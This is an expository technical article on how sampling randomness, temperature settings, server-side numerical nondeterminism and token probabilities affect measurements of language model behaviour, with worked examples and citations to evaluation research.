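# Separating sampling randomness from stable tendencies in language model outputs

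## What is random in a language model's output, and what is fixed?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage such as a user's question, the network computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a separate procedure uses those probabilities to pick one piece at random. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all build their answers this way, which is why the same question can get different answers. Tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it gives sound medical advice or which of two job candidates it favours, therefore mix two sources of variation. Some of the variation comes from the random pick, and the rest comes from the probabilities, which the model computes and which may change when someone rewords the question. Separating the two requires both statistics and a decision about what counts as the same question.

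The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has 50,257, and some current models have more than 200,000 (Pietsch, 2026, *Words as Difference Makers*).

### The generation loop

Generation is a loop, and Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, set it out in a form that keeps the network and the random pick apart. The loop starts from the context, meaning the prompt plus whatever part of the answer already exists. The network turns the context into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A second component, the sampler, divides every logit by a number called the temperature and passes the results through the softmax function, which makes them positive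 and makes them add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and p_i is the probability that the sampler picks token i. The sampler may discard unlikely tokens before it draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends the drawn token to the context, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end of the answer or the answer reaches a length limit.

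Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top token has probability 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. Other temperatures give other chances from the same logits (rounded to two places):

| Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

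Temperature never changes the order of the tokens. It changes the odds between them, which for any two tokens are exp((z_i − z_j) / T) to one. The odds of the top token against the runner-up are 7.4 to one at T = 0.5 and only 1.6 to one at T = 2. As T approaches zero the top token takes all the probability and sampling turns into greedy decoding, where the most probable token always wins. (Whether a real system behaves that way when a user sets the temperature to zero is a separate matter.)

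Truncation discards unlikely tokens, and it has two common forms. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases the sampler rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With the three tokens above, T = 1 and p = 0.9, the top two tokens together hold 0.91, so the third is dropped and the remaining tokens' probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. At T = 2 the same threshold keeps all three tokens. At T = 0.5 a threshold of 0.85 keeps only one, so the output is certain even though the temperature is well above zero.

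Sampling became the normal way to run language models because greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, tended to get stuck in loops. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* reports an experiment that generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 and counted how many ended in a loop, with one phrase occurring at least three times. Greedy decoding looped in 74 percent of passages, compared with 0.36 percent for top-p sampling with p = 0.95 and 0.28 percent for human text. GPT-2 is small and old, and the experiment tested open-ended continuation, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would loop. Pietsch adds a more principled reason for sampling. The text so far leaves out much that determines what a person would write next, such as the writer's psychology and situation, so a model should predict a distribution over tokens rather than a single token.

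### Weights, prompt, settings, noise

Everything that goes into an answer fits into four slots. Write θ for the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed), x for the prompt, s for the settings such as temperature and truncation, and u for the noise, a list of random numbers with one entry for each token. Then the output y is a function of these:

y = F(θ, x, s, u)

If the random numbers used in sampling are treated as an input, then the model, the prompt and those numbers together determine the output. Simmons (2025) treats them this way explicitly in *Heads or Tails*, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues use the same structure. This assumes exact arithmetic. Real hardware adds small rounding differences that depend, for instance, on which other users' requests the machine is processing at the same moment. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) rightly separates these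 differences from the deliberate randomness of sampling.

The policy is what remains when the noise varies and the other inputs stay put. For a given model and given settings, it is the set of probabilities with which each output follows each prompt:

π(y | x) = the probability, over random u, that F(θ, x, s, u) = y

The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy assigns probabilities to the actions available in each state. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) applies the term to language models by treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

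People usually care about which answer a model gives, not its exact wording. "Yes", "Yes, it is" and three paragraphs that end in agreement all belong to one answer class, whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of every text in it. Suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.6, "No" with 0.2 and "Well" with 0.2, and half of the answers that open with "Well" end in yes. The model then answers yes with probability 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, which can't be read from the first token's probabilities alone. When a model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, nearly all the texts that end in yes open with some other word.

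The sampling settings are part of the policy, even though users can often change them without changing the weights. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) in effect treats one model under two settings as two models. Simmons gives the example of a language model that simulates a coin toss and assigns heads a probability of 0.51 and tails 0.49 under each of three wordings ("flip a coin", "toss a coin", "simulate a coin"). A sampler that draws between the two tokens with these probabilities simulates a nearly fair coin, while a greedy sampler produces heads every time.

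Outside researchers cannot always choose the settings. The model-routing service OpenRouter says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page, support for such parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. When the provider fixes the settings, repeated sampling measures the model's policy at those settings but does not directly show its policy at any other temperature.

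### In what sense the draw is random

The noise u almost always comes from a pseudorandom number generator rather than a physical source of randomness. The generator is a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called a seed and produces a sequence that looks random. Programmers usually use their software's default generator. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026), for example, names the Mersenne Twister (the default in the programming language Python), PCG (the default in the numerical library NumPy) and Philox (which the machine-learning library PyTorch uses on graphics processors). The seed may come from the clock or from another program, or a researcher may fix it so that a run repeats exactly.

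Beckers describes a simple method for choosing a token with a pseudorandom number. The sampler puts the tokens in a fixed order, adds up their probabilities until the total passes the number, and picks the last token added. With the three tokens above at T = 1, the running totals are 0.67, 0.91 and 1, so a random number of 0.50 gives the first token, 0.80 the second and 0.95 the third. PyTorch's default sampler uses a different formula, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues note, but over many draws it picks each token as often as this method does.

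So the draw is, strictly speaking, determined. Beckers distinguishes a literal reading of a language model, which includes the generator and its seed, from an idealised reading, which treats each token as a truly random variable, and prefers the idealised one. The choice matters little here, because the generator's numbers do not depend on what the prompt means or what the weights contain, and so carry no information about either. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the random number is 0.83, the answer is "no". The 0.7 comes from the model, but nothing about the model or the question explains why this run produced "no" when the previous one produced "yes".

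The independence also means that the randomness comes from the sampler, and a model has no random source of its own to use on request. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three of Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. Against an even patrol, an attacker who learns the pattern and targets the least-guarded server should succeed 75 percent of the time. Against the models' actual choices, the attacker would succeed 96.6 percent of the time in the best case and 99.9 percent in the other two, because the models almost never inspected one of the servers. The sampler worked correctly, but the probabilities it received were lopsided. The paper also examines these probabilities directly in Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, which had to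 pick a digit from 0 to 9 without a reasoning trace. One digit had 66 percent and another 31 percent. In the version of the model from before its final training stages, every digit had between 5 and 14 percent. The preference for certain digits is a feature of the policy, and it shows up in the outputs because the sampler draws at random according to the policy's probabilities.

Watermarking is the exception, because it can tie the noise to a secret key so that a provider can recognise text its models wrote. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the scheme that Google uses in Gemini. At each step, a hash function scrambles the last four tokens and the key into a random-looking number, called the seed. The seed determines a score for every token in the vocabulary in each of several rounds. The sampler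 draws candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament among them, in which the higher score wins each match. The resulting text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce, and whoever holds the key can detect this.

A single-round tournament shows how this affects the probabilities. Suppose the model gives yes a probability of 0.7 and no 0.3, the sampler draws two candidates, and the seed determines whether each word scores 0 or 1, with equal probability. If yes scores 1 and no scores 0, yes wins unless both candidates are no, so its probability is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If the scores are reversed, yes wins only if both candidates are yes, so its probability is 0.7² = 0.49. If the scores tie, its probability stays at 0.7. Averaged over seeds, the probability of yes is 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7, the same as the model's.

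In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, ordinary users' approval rates with and without the watermark differed by only 0.01 percentage points. But the watermark can mislead a researcher who sends one prompt a thousand times. The tokens just before the answer are the same every time, so the seed is too, and the measured proportion may settle near 0.91 or 0.49 with no sign that it is wrong. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their standard configuration makes responses less diverse from one to the next. They also describe a variant that remembers contexts across responses and switches the watermark off when one recurs, but this makes the watermark harder to detect.

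### One draw, one prompt, many prompts

Claims about what a model "does" can refer to three different things. The first is a single draw, such as an output of "yes" on one occasion. The second is the distribution at one prompt, such as a 0.7 probability of "yes" for an exact text under particular settings. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses such distributions for travel choices, where the prompt gives a departure airport and a type of traveller and the model spreads its probability over a list of destinations. The third is the pattern of distributions across prompts, and in particular across wordings, meaning prompts intended to ask the same thing. The policy contains this whole pattern, of which a single prompt shows one distribution.

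Evaluations often test a model on one wording of each question and report the result as though it held across wordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) criticises standard benchmarks for this, because a good average score can hide the fact that a model's answers change when the questions are paraphrased.

For example, a researcher could ask three hypothetical models the same yes-or-no question, choosing from a large pool of wordings.

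- Model A answers yes with probability 0.7 on every wording.
- Model B always answers yes on seven wordings out of ten and always answers no on the other three.
- Model C answers yes with probability 0.9 on half of the wordings and 0.5 on the rest.

All three average 70 percent yes. If the researcher picks wordings at random from the pool and takes one answer to each, every answer has a 0.7 chance of being yes, whatever the earlier answers were. The results therefore have the same distribution for all three models, and ten thousand wordings distinguish them no better than ten do. (If the pool contains exactly ten wordings and the researcher uses them all, model B must give exactly seven yeses, so a count of six would rule it out. A count of seven would be consistent with all three models, since model A produces it with probability 0.27 and model C with 0.30.) Taking a second answer to each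 wording begins to distinguish the models, because the two answers agree 58 percent of the time for model A, 66 percent for model C and always for model B.

Suppose the researcher summarizes the results as "the model prefers yes", although three in ten answers were no. The summary fits model A, which prefers yes on every wording. Each of its no answers was an unlucky draw, and the same prompt would probably give yes next time. Model B prefers yes on most wordings and no on the others. Chance played no part in its no answers, which will recur every time the researcher repeats those prompts, so the researcher has to explain what those wordings have in common. Five out of every six of model C's no answers come from the half of the pool where it splits evenly between yes and no, and on those wordings it has no preference.

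The difference also matters when a user asks the same question nine times and goes with the majority answer. This makes a yes from model A much more dependable, but it doesn't help with model B, which will give the same answer all nine times. The user may mistake that agreement for confidence.

Real models may not resemble any of the three, and finding out takes both repeated draws and reworded prompts. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used both to test Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical dilemmas with two options, with ten draws for each version of a case at temperature 1. When the text stayed the same, about 3 percent of answers differed from the model's usual choice. When paraphrases replaced the phrases that carried the ethical weight, the average stayed under 9 percent, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.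 Model A would have scored 30 percent on both measures. Model B, starting from a wording that gets yes, would have scored zero on the first and 30 percent on the second. On these cases, the three systems were far steadier than any of the imaginary models, but an average of 9 percent could mean that every case wavers slightly or that one case in eleven reverses completely when the wording changes.

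## Does setting the temperature to zero remove the randomness?

Researchers who want repeatable results often set the temperature to zero, which should make the sampler take the most probable token at every step. This removes most of the sampling noise, but it also changes the policy, and on ordinary servers it doesn't guarantee the same text twice.

### A different policy

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a 51 to 49 split between two tokens gives the same output as a 99 to 1 split. If the three hypothetical models from the previous section all answer in a single token, then at temperature zero model A answers yes on every wording, although three in ten of its sampled answers were no. Model B's answers don't change. Model C answers yes wherever yes had a probability of 0.9, but where yes and no tie at 0.5, its answer depends on how the software breaks ties.

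Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise and works through two examples. Both concern a test made of true/false questions, which a model answers in one token, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Write x for the model's probability of a right answer to a given question at temperature 1. If a researcher picks a question at random and draws one answer, the variance of the score has two parts:

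Var(score) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]

The first part is the variance between questions, and the second is the average within-prompt variance, which comes from sampling noise.

In the first example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average within-prompt variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always scores 1 on questions where x was above 0.5 and 0 on those where it was below. Half the questions fall in each group, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4 and the within-prompt variance falls to zero.

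The total variance has not changed. Questions with x = 0.6 and x = 0.4 used to give similar, noisy results. At temperature zero, the model always gets the first right and the second wrong, so the variation that came from sampling is now variation between questions.

Replacing sampling noise with variance between questions makes the error harder to reduce. A researcher can reduce sampling noise by drawing more answers to each question or by reading the token probabilities directly, but variance between questions shrinks only with more questions. With 100 questions at temperature zero, the standard error of the average score (its typical chance error) is 5 percentage points, however often the researcher repeats the test. At temperature 1, it starts at 5 points with one answer per question and falls towards 2.9 as the researcher draws more answers. Reaching 2.9 at temperature zero would take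 300 questions.

In the second example, x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, as might happen if the model did better than guessing on most questions. Three quarters of the questions have x above 0.5, so setting the temperature to zero raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

| | x from 0 to 1, T = 1 | x from 0 to 1, T = 0 | x from 1/3 to 1, T = 1 | x from 1/3 to 1, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
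| Average score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Variance between questions | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/27 | 3/16 |
| Average within-prompt variance | 1/6 | 0 | 5/27 | 0 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 3/16 |

Setting the temperature to zero slightly reduces the total variance here, so the results look cleaner, but they are off by more than 8 percentage points as an estimate of the model's performance at temperature 1. Using 1,000 questions brings the standard error at temperature zero down to about 1.4 points but doesn't remove this bias.

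*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares people with language models on a task in which they choose their own learning goals. It includes a rerun at temperature zero for the models whose temperature could be set to zero. In the rerun, all the remaining variance in the models' results came from differences between the ten versions of the task. Most findings held up, but Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, became much more repetitive. Its average performance was still similar to people's, but its scores now fell into two clusters.

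Greedy decoding can also cause failures that sampling mostly avoids. The loops that were common in GPT-2 still occur in much newer models when the prompt is long. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested four temperatures and found that endless repetition steadily decreased as the temperature rose from 0 to 1 in eight of the ten models with a notable looping problem. Qwen3 Next 80B looped in 4.8 percent of its answers at temperature zero when prompts were about 200,000 tokens long, and it never looped when they were 32,000 tokens long.

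### The likeliest token and the likeliest answer

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which gives the model's most likely answer if the answer is one token long but may not if it is longer. In an example adapted from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and each answer is two tokens long. The answer ab has probability 0.44, ba and bb have 0.28 each, and aa has zero. The first token is therefore b with probability 0.56, so greedy decoding picks b. It can then produce only ba or bb, each of which is less likely than ab.

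Low temperatures above zero have the same defect. At T = 0.5, the sampler squares each token's probability and rescales, so the first token is *a* with probability 0.44² / (0.44² + 0.56²), or 0.38. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead would give 0.44² / (0.44² + 0.28² + 0.28²), or 0.55. Karan and Du prove that the two procedures differ in general, and *When are likely answers right?* (2026) makes the same point about truncation.

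The greedy text may also be text that sampling would very rarely produce. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model whose top token has a probability of 0.45 at each step. The chance of sampling the top token at all of ten steps is 0.45¹⁰, or about one in 2,900.

Greedy decoding can return a minority answer, which matters more for most tests. Suppose an answer opens with "No" with probability 0.4, "Yes" with 0.3 and "Well" with 0.3, and every answer that opens with "Well" ends in yes. The model answers yes 60 percent of the time at temperature 1 but always answers no at temperature zero. So Miller's rounding at 0.5 is exact only for one-token answers. When a model writes a reasoning trace first, greedy decoding follows just one of an enormous number of possible traces, and that trace may end in an answer that most of the others don't reach.

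### Why the text still varies

Sometimes the setting has no effect. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it. A GPT-5 model rejected a temperature of 0.2 and accepted only the default of 1, according to an error message a user posted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Without an error, a researcher may not notice that the setting had no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, requested temperature zero on every call. The setting had no effect on OpenAI's reasoning models, and the requests went through OpenRouter without an error. DeepSeek's documentation describes the same behaviour for its reasoning model.

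Models that do apply the setting can still vary in their output, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. A computer stores each number with a limited count of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact total is 1242. Working from left to right, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and the same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair gives 1230 and the second gives 8, which makes 1238, and this rounds to 1240.

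Outputs can still vary at temperature zero, mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes several users' requests together, and the way its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) divide up a sum depends on how many requests there are. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that adds four numbers in pairs, on two cores, when a request is alone. When there are four requests, each core takes whole requests and adds their numbers from left to right. In the three-digit example, sharing a batch with other requests would change the total from 1240 to 1230. Many people have instead blamed the graphics chip's cores, which work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that this explanation is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, run a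 thousand times on the same chip, gives exactly the same result, and the computations that turn a prompt into logits normally contain no step that depends on which core finishes first.

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch, and the standard kernels mostly are not. The server is still deterministic in the sense that an identical batch would give identical results. But a user controls only one request in the batch, and from that user's side the rest is chance. In the notation of the previous section, the output has a fifth input, e, for the conditions on the server:

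y = F(θ, x, s, u, e)

Setting the temperature to zero makes u irrelevant but does not affect e. *GYROval* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

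### From a rounding error to another text

Most rounding errors are far too small to change a token. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses a simple bound to show when they can. If rounding moves each logit by at most ε, it can lower the top token's logit by ε and raise the runner-up's by ε, so the two can swap places only if their logits differ by no more than about 2ε. For example, errors of 0.01 can swap tokens with logits of 15.00 and 14.99. Tokens with these logits are almost equally probable, at 50.25% and 49.75% if all other tokens have negligible probability.

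Chu and colleagues measured how often this happens in five open models, on mathematics and programming problems. They compared greedy decoding in batches of various sizes with a deterministic reference run and counted only the steps before the two texts first differed. The chosen token changed at 0.3 to 1.3 percent of these steps. In four of the five models, the token from one run was always among the top three candidates in the other.

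Small rates of change add up over a long answer. If 0.5 percent of steps change and the changes are independent, 63 percent of 200-token answers will contain at least one. A single change can alter the rest of the answer, because the new token becomes part of the context for everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to Llama-3.1-8B, first alone and then amid other traffic. The two answers to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most pairs differed again almost at once.

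The probabilities also vary between runs, even when the text stays the same. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times in batches with other, randomly chosen prompts and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90 percent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the runs, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 points. The large variations were in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. They grew with the batch size and were similar across models, model sizes and four types of chip.

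Fu and colleagues attributed this pattern to the softmax function, because the logits fluctuated by about the same amount everywhere. With two candidate tokens, a small change d in the gap between their logits changes the top token's probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.525, while a probability of 0.99 rises only to 0.991.

They conclude that rounding probably also affects text at temperatures above zero. It does, in that the same random number may now select a different token. But the effect is mild for someone who only wants to know how often a model answers yes. Over many draws, the proportion of yeses approaches the average probability, and small fluctuations around that average don't change this. Greedy decoding magnifies the fluctuations. Suppose the only possible answers are yes and no, and the probability of yes is normally distributed across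 runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Greedy decoding then answers yes in about 69 percent of runs if the average probability is 0.505, 84 percent if it is 0.51, and practically 100 percent if it is 0.55.

The proportions from repeated runs at temperature zero therefore don't estimate the model's probabilities. In the Feynman test, 992 of 1,000 answers gave Queens, but rounding could produce the other eight only if the two continuations had nearly equal probabilities. At temperature 1, the model would probably have split much more evenly between them.

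### Background temperature

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a single number for this leftover variation, called the background temperature. Suppose that under particular server conditions, a service at temperature zero varies as much as an ideal system, whose only randomness comes from sampling, would at temperature 0.05. The service's equivalent temperature under those conditions is then 0.05. The background temperature is the average of these equivalent temperatures over all the conditions in which the service runs.

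No ideal system is available, so Messina and Scotta used a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, on a stable machine of their own. They gave it 200 questions, drew 32 short answers to each at many temperatures, and recorded the share of the most common answer for each question. They then put the same questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano 100 times each at temperature zero, and found that the small model's spread of shares came closest to matching at a temperature of 0.05. A second reference model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave 0.10, and the published estimate is the average, 0.075. With 30 questions instead of 200, the estimates were 0.065 for gemini-2.0-flash and 0.015 for grok-3-mini. Claude-sonnet-4 gave identical answers every time, so its estimate was zero.

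These are pilot figures for models that newer ones have replaced, and the answers were at most 32 tokens long. The Feynman texts did not diverge until token 103, so a score of zero on such short answers is weak evidence about long ones. Two models on the same server, with the same rounding errors, would also get different background temperatures if one of them came close to a tie more often. The measure therefore describes how much a particular service varies reasonably well, but it is a poor way to compare servers. Because of the twofold gap between the reference models, the second decimal place is not very informative.

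### The price of identical output

A provider can remove the variation by making its kernels batch-invariant, but this slows generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that took 26 seconds on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, took 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang, a similar program, and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for deterministic output could slow the other requests in its batch. In a batch of eleven, one such request reduced total output from 931 tokens per second to 415. Zhao and colleagues reported losses of up to 74 percent for some large models. In contrast, *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8 percent extra delay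 with its own kernels on one generation of Nvidia chips.

Newer methods avoid some of the slowdown. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but process each prompt separately, then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries while generating the answers, so that the order of addition stays the same. This raised throughput by 15 to 324 percent over batch-invariant serving, though it suits busy servers better than quiet ones. Chu and colleagues recompute only the steps where the top two logits are close. For Llama-3.1-8B, that meant recomputing about 19 percent of steps, and the texts then matched every time.

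Even a server's deterministic mode may not be fully deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two configurations each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes, varying conditions such as the batch size and whether the server reused earlier work. Three of the four configurations gave identical logits throughout with Llama-3.1-8B, but all four gave different logits in every kind of test with Google's Gemma3-4B. Different logits usually still lead to the same token. The researchers' own system, whose design comes with a formal proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons.

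A researcher who controls the server can get repeatable results without setting the temperature to zero. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request, so the same prompt and seed give the same output even at temperature 1. The researcher can then repeat the experiment without changing the policy being studied.

### When temperature zero is the right setting

Miller advises against lowering the temperature except when the test is meant to study the model at the new temperature. A company that sorts customer complaints with a model at temperature zero, for example, should test it at that temperature. The rise from 67 to 75 percent in Miller's second example would then be a real gain in accuracy rather than bias. For a chatbot that answers at temperature 1, 75 percent would overstate the accuracy its users get.

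Repeated runs can still be necessary at temperature zero. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined a safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses a language model to mark answers as pass or fail. The program did not set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1, and some borderline items split almost evenly between pass and fail over 20 runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation, but the verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items still changed from run to run, even when the sampler could choose only the top token. Tamba recommends that such programs report how often the grader's verdicts change between runs alongside the scores.

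## What do token probabilities show that samples cannot?

When a model's answer is one token long, a researcher can read its probability from a single request without drawing any samples. Suppose a prompt asks for "Yes" or "No" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7. Software that reports token probabilities usually gives their natural logarithms, or logprobs, so the output shows −0.357, and exp(−0.357) is 0.70. If the researcher instead estimated the probability from 100 sampled answers, the estimate would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,100 samples.

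Token probabilities have a larger advantage for rare answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability 0.001, 100 samples will miss it nine times out of ten, but a single request can return its logprob of −6.9.

Miller recommends scoring by token probability when a test needs only a one-token answer. A question on which the right answer has probability 0.8 then scores 0.8, rather than 1 or 0 depending on which answer is sampled. This removes the within-prompt variance and, unlike setting the temperature to zero, does not change the policy. In Miller's example, where the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the variance of a question's score is 1/12 with token probabilities and 1/8 with the average of four draws.

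A token probability is exact only for the run it was read from, because rounding shifts the probabilities between runs, so averaging a few readings makes sense on a busy server. Mid-range probabilities shift the most. Fu and colleagues suggest that, because of this pattern, the probabilities from a single run may be enough to predict how much rounding will change a model's text.

### From tokens to answers

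The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all its spellings. "Yes", "yes", "YES" and "Yes" with a space in front are normally four different tokens. If their probabilities are 0.52, 0.11, 0.02 and 0.05, the model answers yes with probability 0.70, but counting only the first spelling gives 0.52. Some services list only the most likely tokens, so the sum may leave out some spellings, but the error is small if the list covers nearly all the probability. If the listed tokens add up to 0.98, the total for any answer is at most 0.02 too low. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark that uses fables to test moral reasoning, obtained the 20 most likely tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o and consistently found the answer labels among them.

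Different answers can also start with the same token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from G-Eval, a method that uses a language model to rate summaries. The prompt ended in a colon with no space after it, and Qwen3-4B gave the five possible ratings a combined first-token probability of only about 0.00001. Putting a space in front of each rating raised the total to 0.994, but all five ratings then began with the same space token, so this probability could not be used to tell the best rating from the worst.

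To find the probability of an answer of several tokens, the researcher multiplies the tokens' probabilities or adds their logprobs. If "New" has probability 0.5, "York" has 0.9 after "New", and the token that ends the answer has 0.8 after "New York", then "New York" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. Without the end token, the product is 0.45, which is the probability of all answers that begin with "New York", including "New York City". To score an answer that the model did not write, the researcher appends it to the prompt as though the model had written it and reads each token's probability.

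This works for a short list of fixed answers, but not when an answer class contains every text that amounts to yes. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁶ possible texts of 20 tokens, and nobody can list all the ones that agree with a statement. Adding up the probabilities of the known ones gives a lower bound, which for long answers is usually too close to zero to be useful.

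### When the first token and the written answer disagree

On multiple-choice tests, a researcher can avoid summing probabilities by comparing the first-token probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and taking the highest as the model's answer. This shortcut is correct if the model replies with only a letter, but chat models often open with a word such as "Sure" or decline to answer.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the option indicated by first-token probabilities differs from the one in the model's written answer. They gave six chat models 414 opinion-survey questions, each with its options in ten different orders, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each written answer. The two choices differed in as many as 66.2 percent of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat, but only 13.3 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused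 much of the mismatch but not all of it. The main comparison used greedy decoding for the text, so sampling noise caused none of the mismatch.

One prompt in the study included a sample reply, "Answer: C", to show the format. With this prompt, Llama2-70b's first-token choice was C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent under an instruction that only asked for a letter first. Its written answers were spread more evenly. First-token probabilities can therefore precisely measure something the researcher did not intend to measure, in this case a tendency to copy the example.

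Average accuracy is a poor check for this problem because disagreements between the two methods can cancel out. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the methods disagreed on 15.1 percent of Mistral-7b v0.1's answers, yet its accuracy was 52.0 percent by one method and 51.2 percent by the other.

When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, written answers also changed less than first-token choices in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) found the same for other changes to the prompt, except in a model whose first token usually matched its written answer. For that model, the two methods were about equally robust. Some of the sensitivity that first-token studies attribute to language models may therefore come from using the first token to determine the answer.

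If the text is sampled, it will sometimes disagree with the first-token method even when the first token is the whole answer. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) shows, for tests of whether models use the right pronouns, that the minimum rate of disagreement depends on the probability of the most likely token. A model that says "yes" with probability 0.7 counts as a "yes" under the first-token method, but 30 percent of its sampled answers are "no". This disagreement is sampling noise, unlike the mismatch that Wang and colleagues measured.

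A common fix is to write the beginning of the reply for the model. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, started each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token. This avoids openers such as "Sure", and also replies such as "A possible answer could be C", where the first token matches an option label but is only an article. Across 14 benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of eight open models by 1.8 to 25.9 points. The largest gain was for Gemma-2-9B, whose MMLU score rose from 33.9 to 72.1 percent, so the original score had mostly measured the format of its replies. However, the added words become part of the context, so the probabilities are those for a slightly different prompt, and accuracy can fall. Gemma-7B's accuracy on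 a test of moral decisions fell from 77.5 to 64.3 percent.

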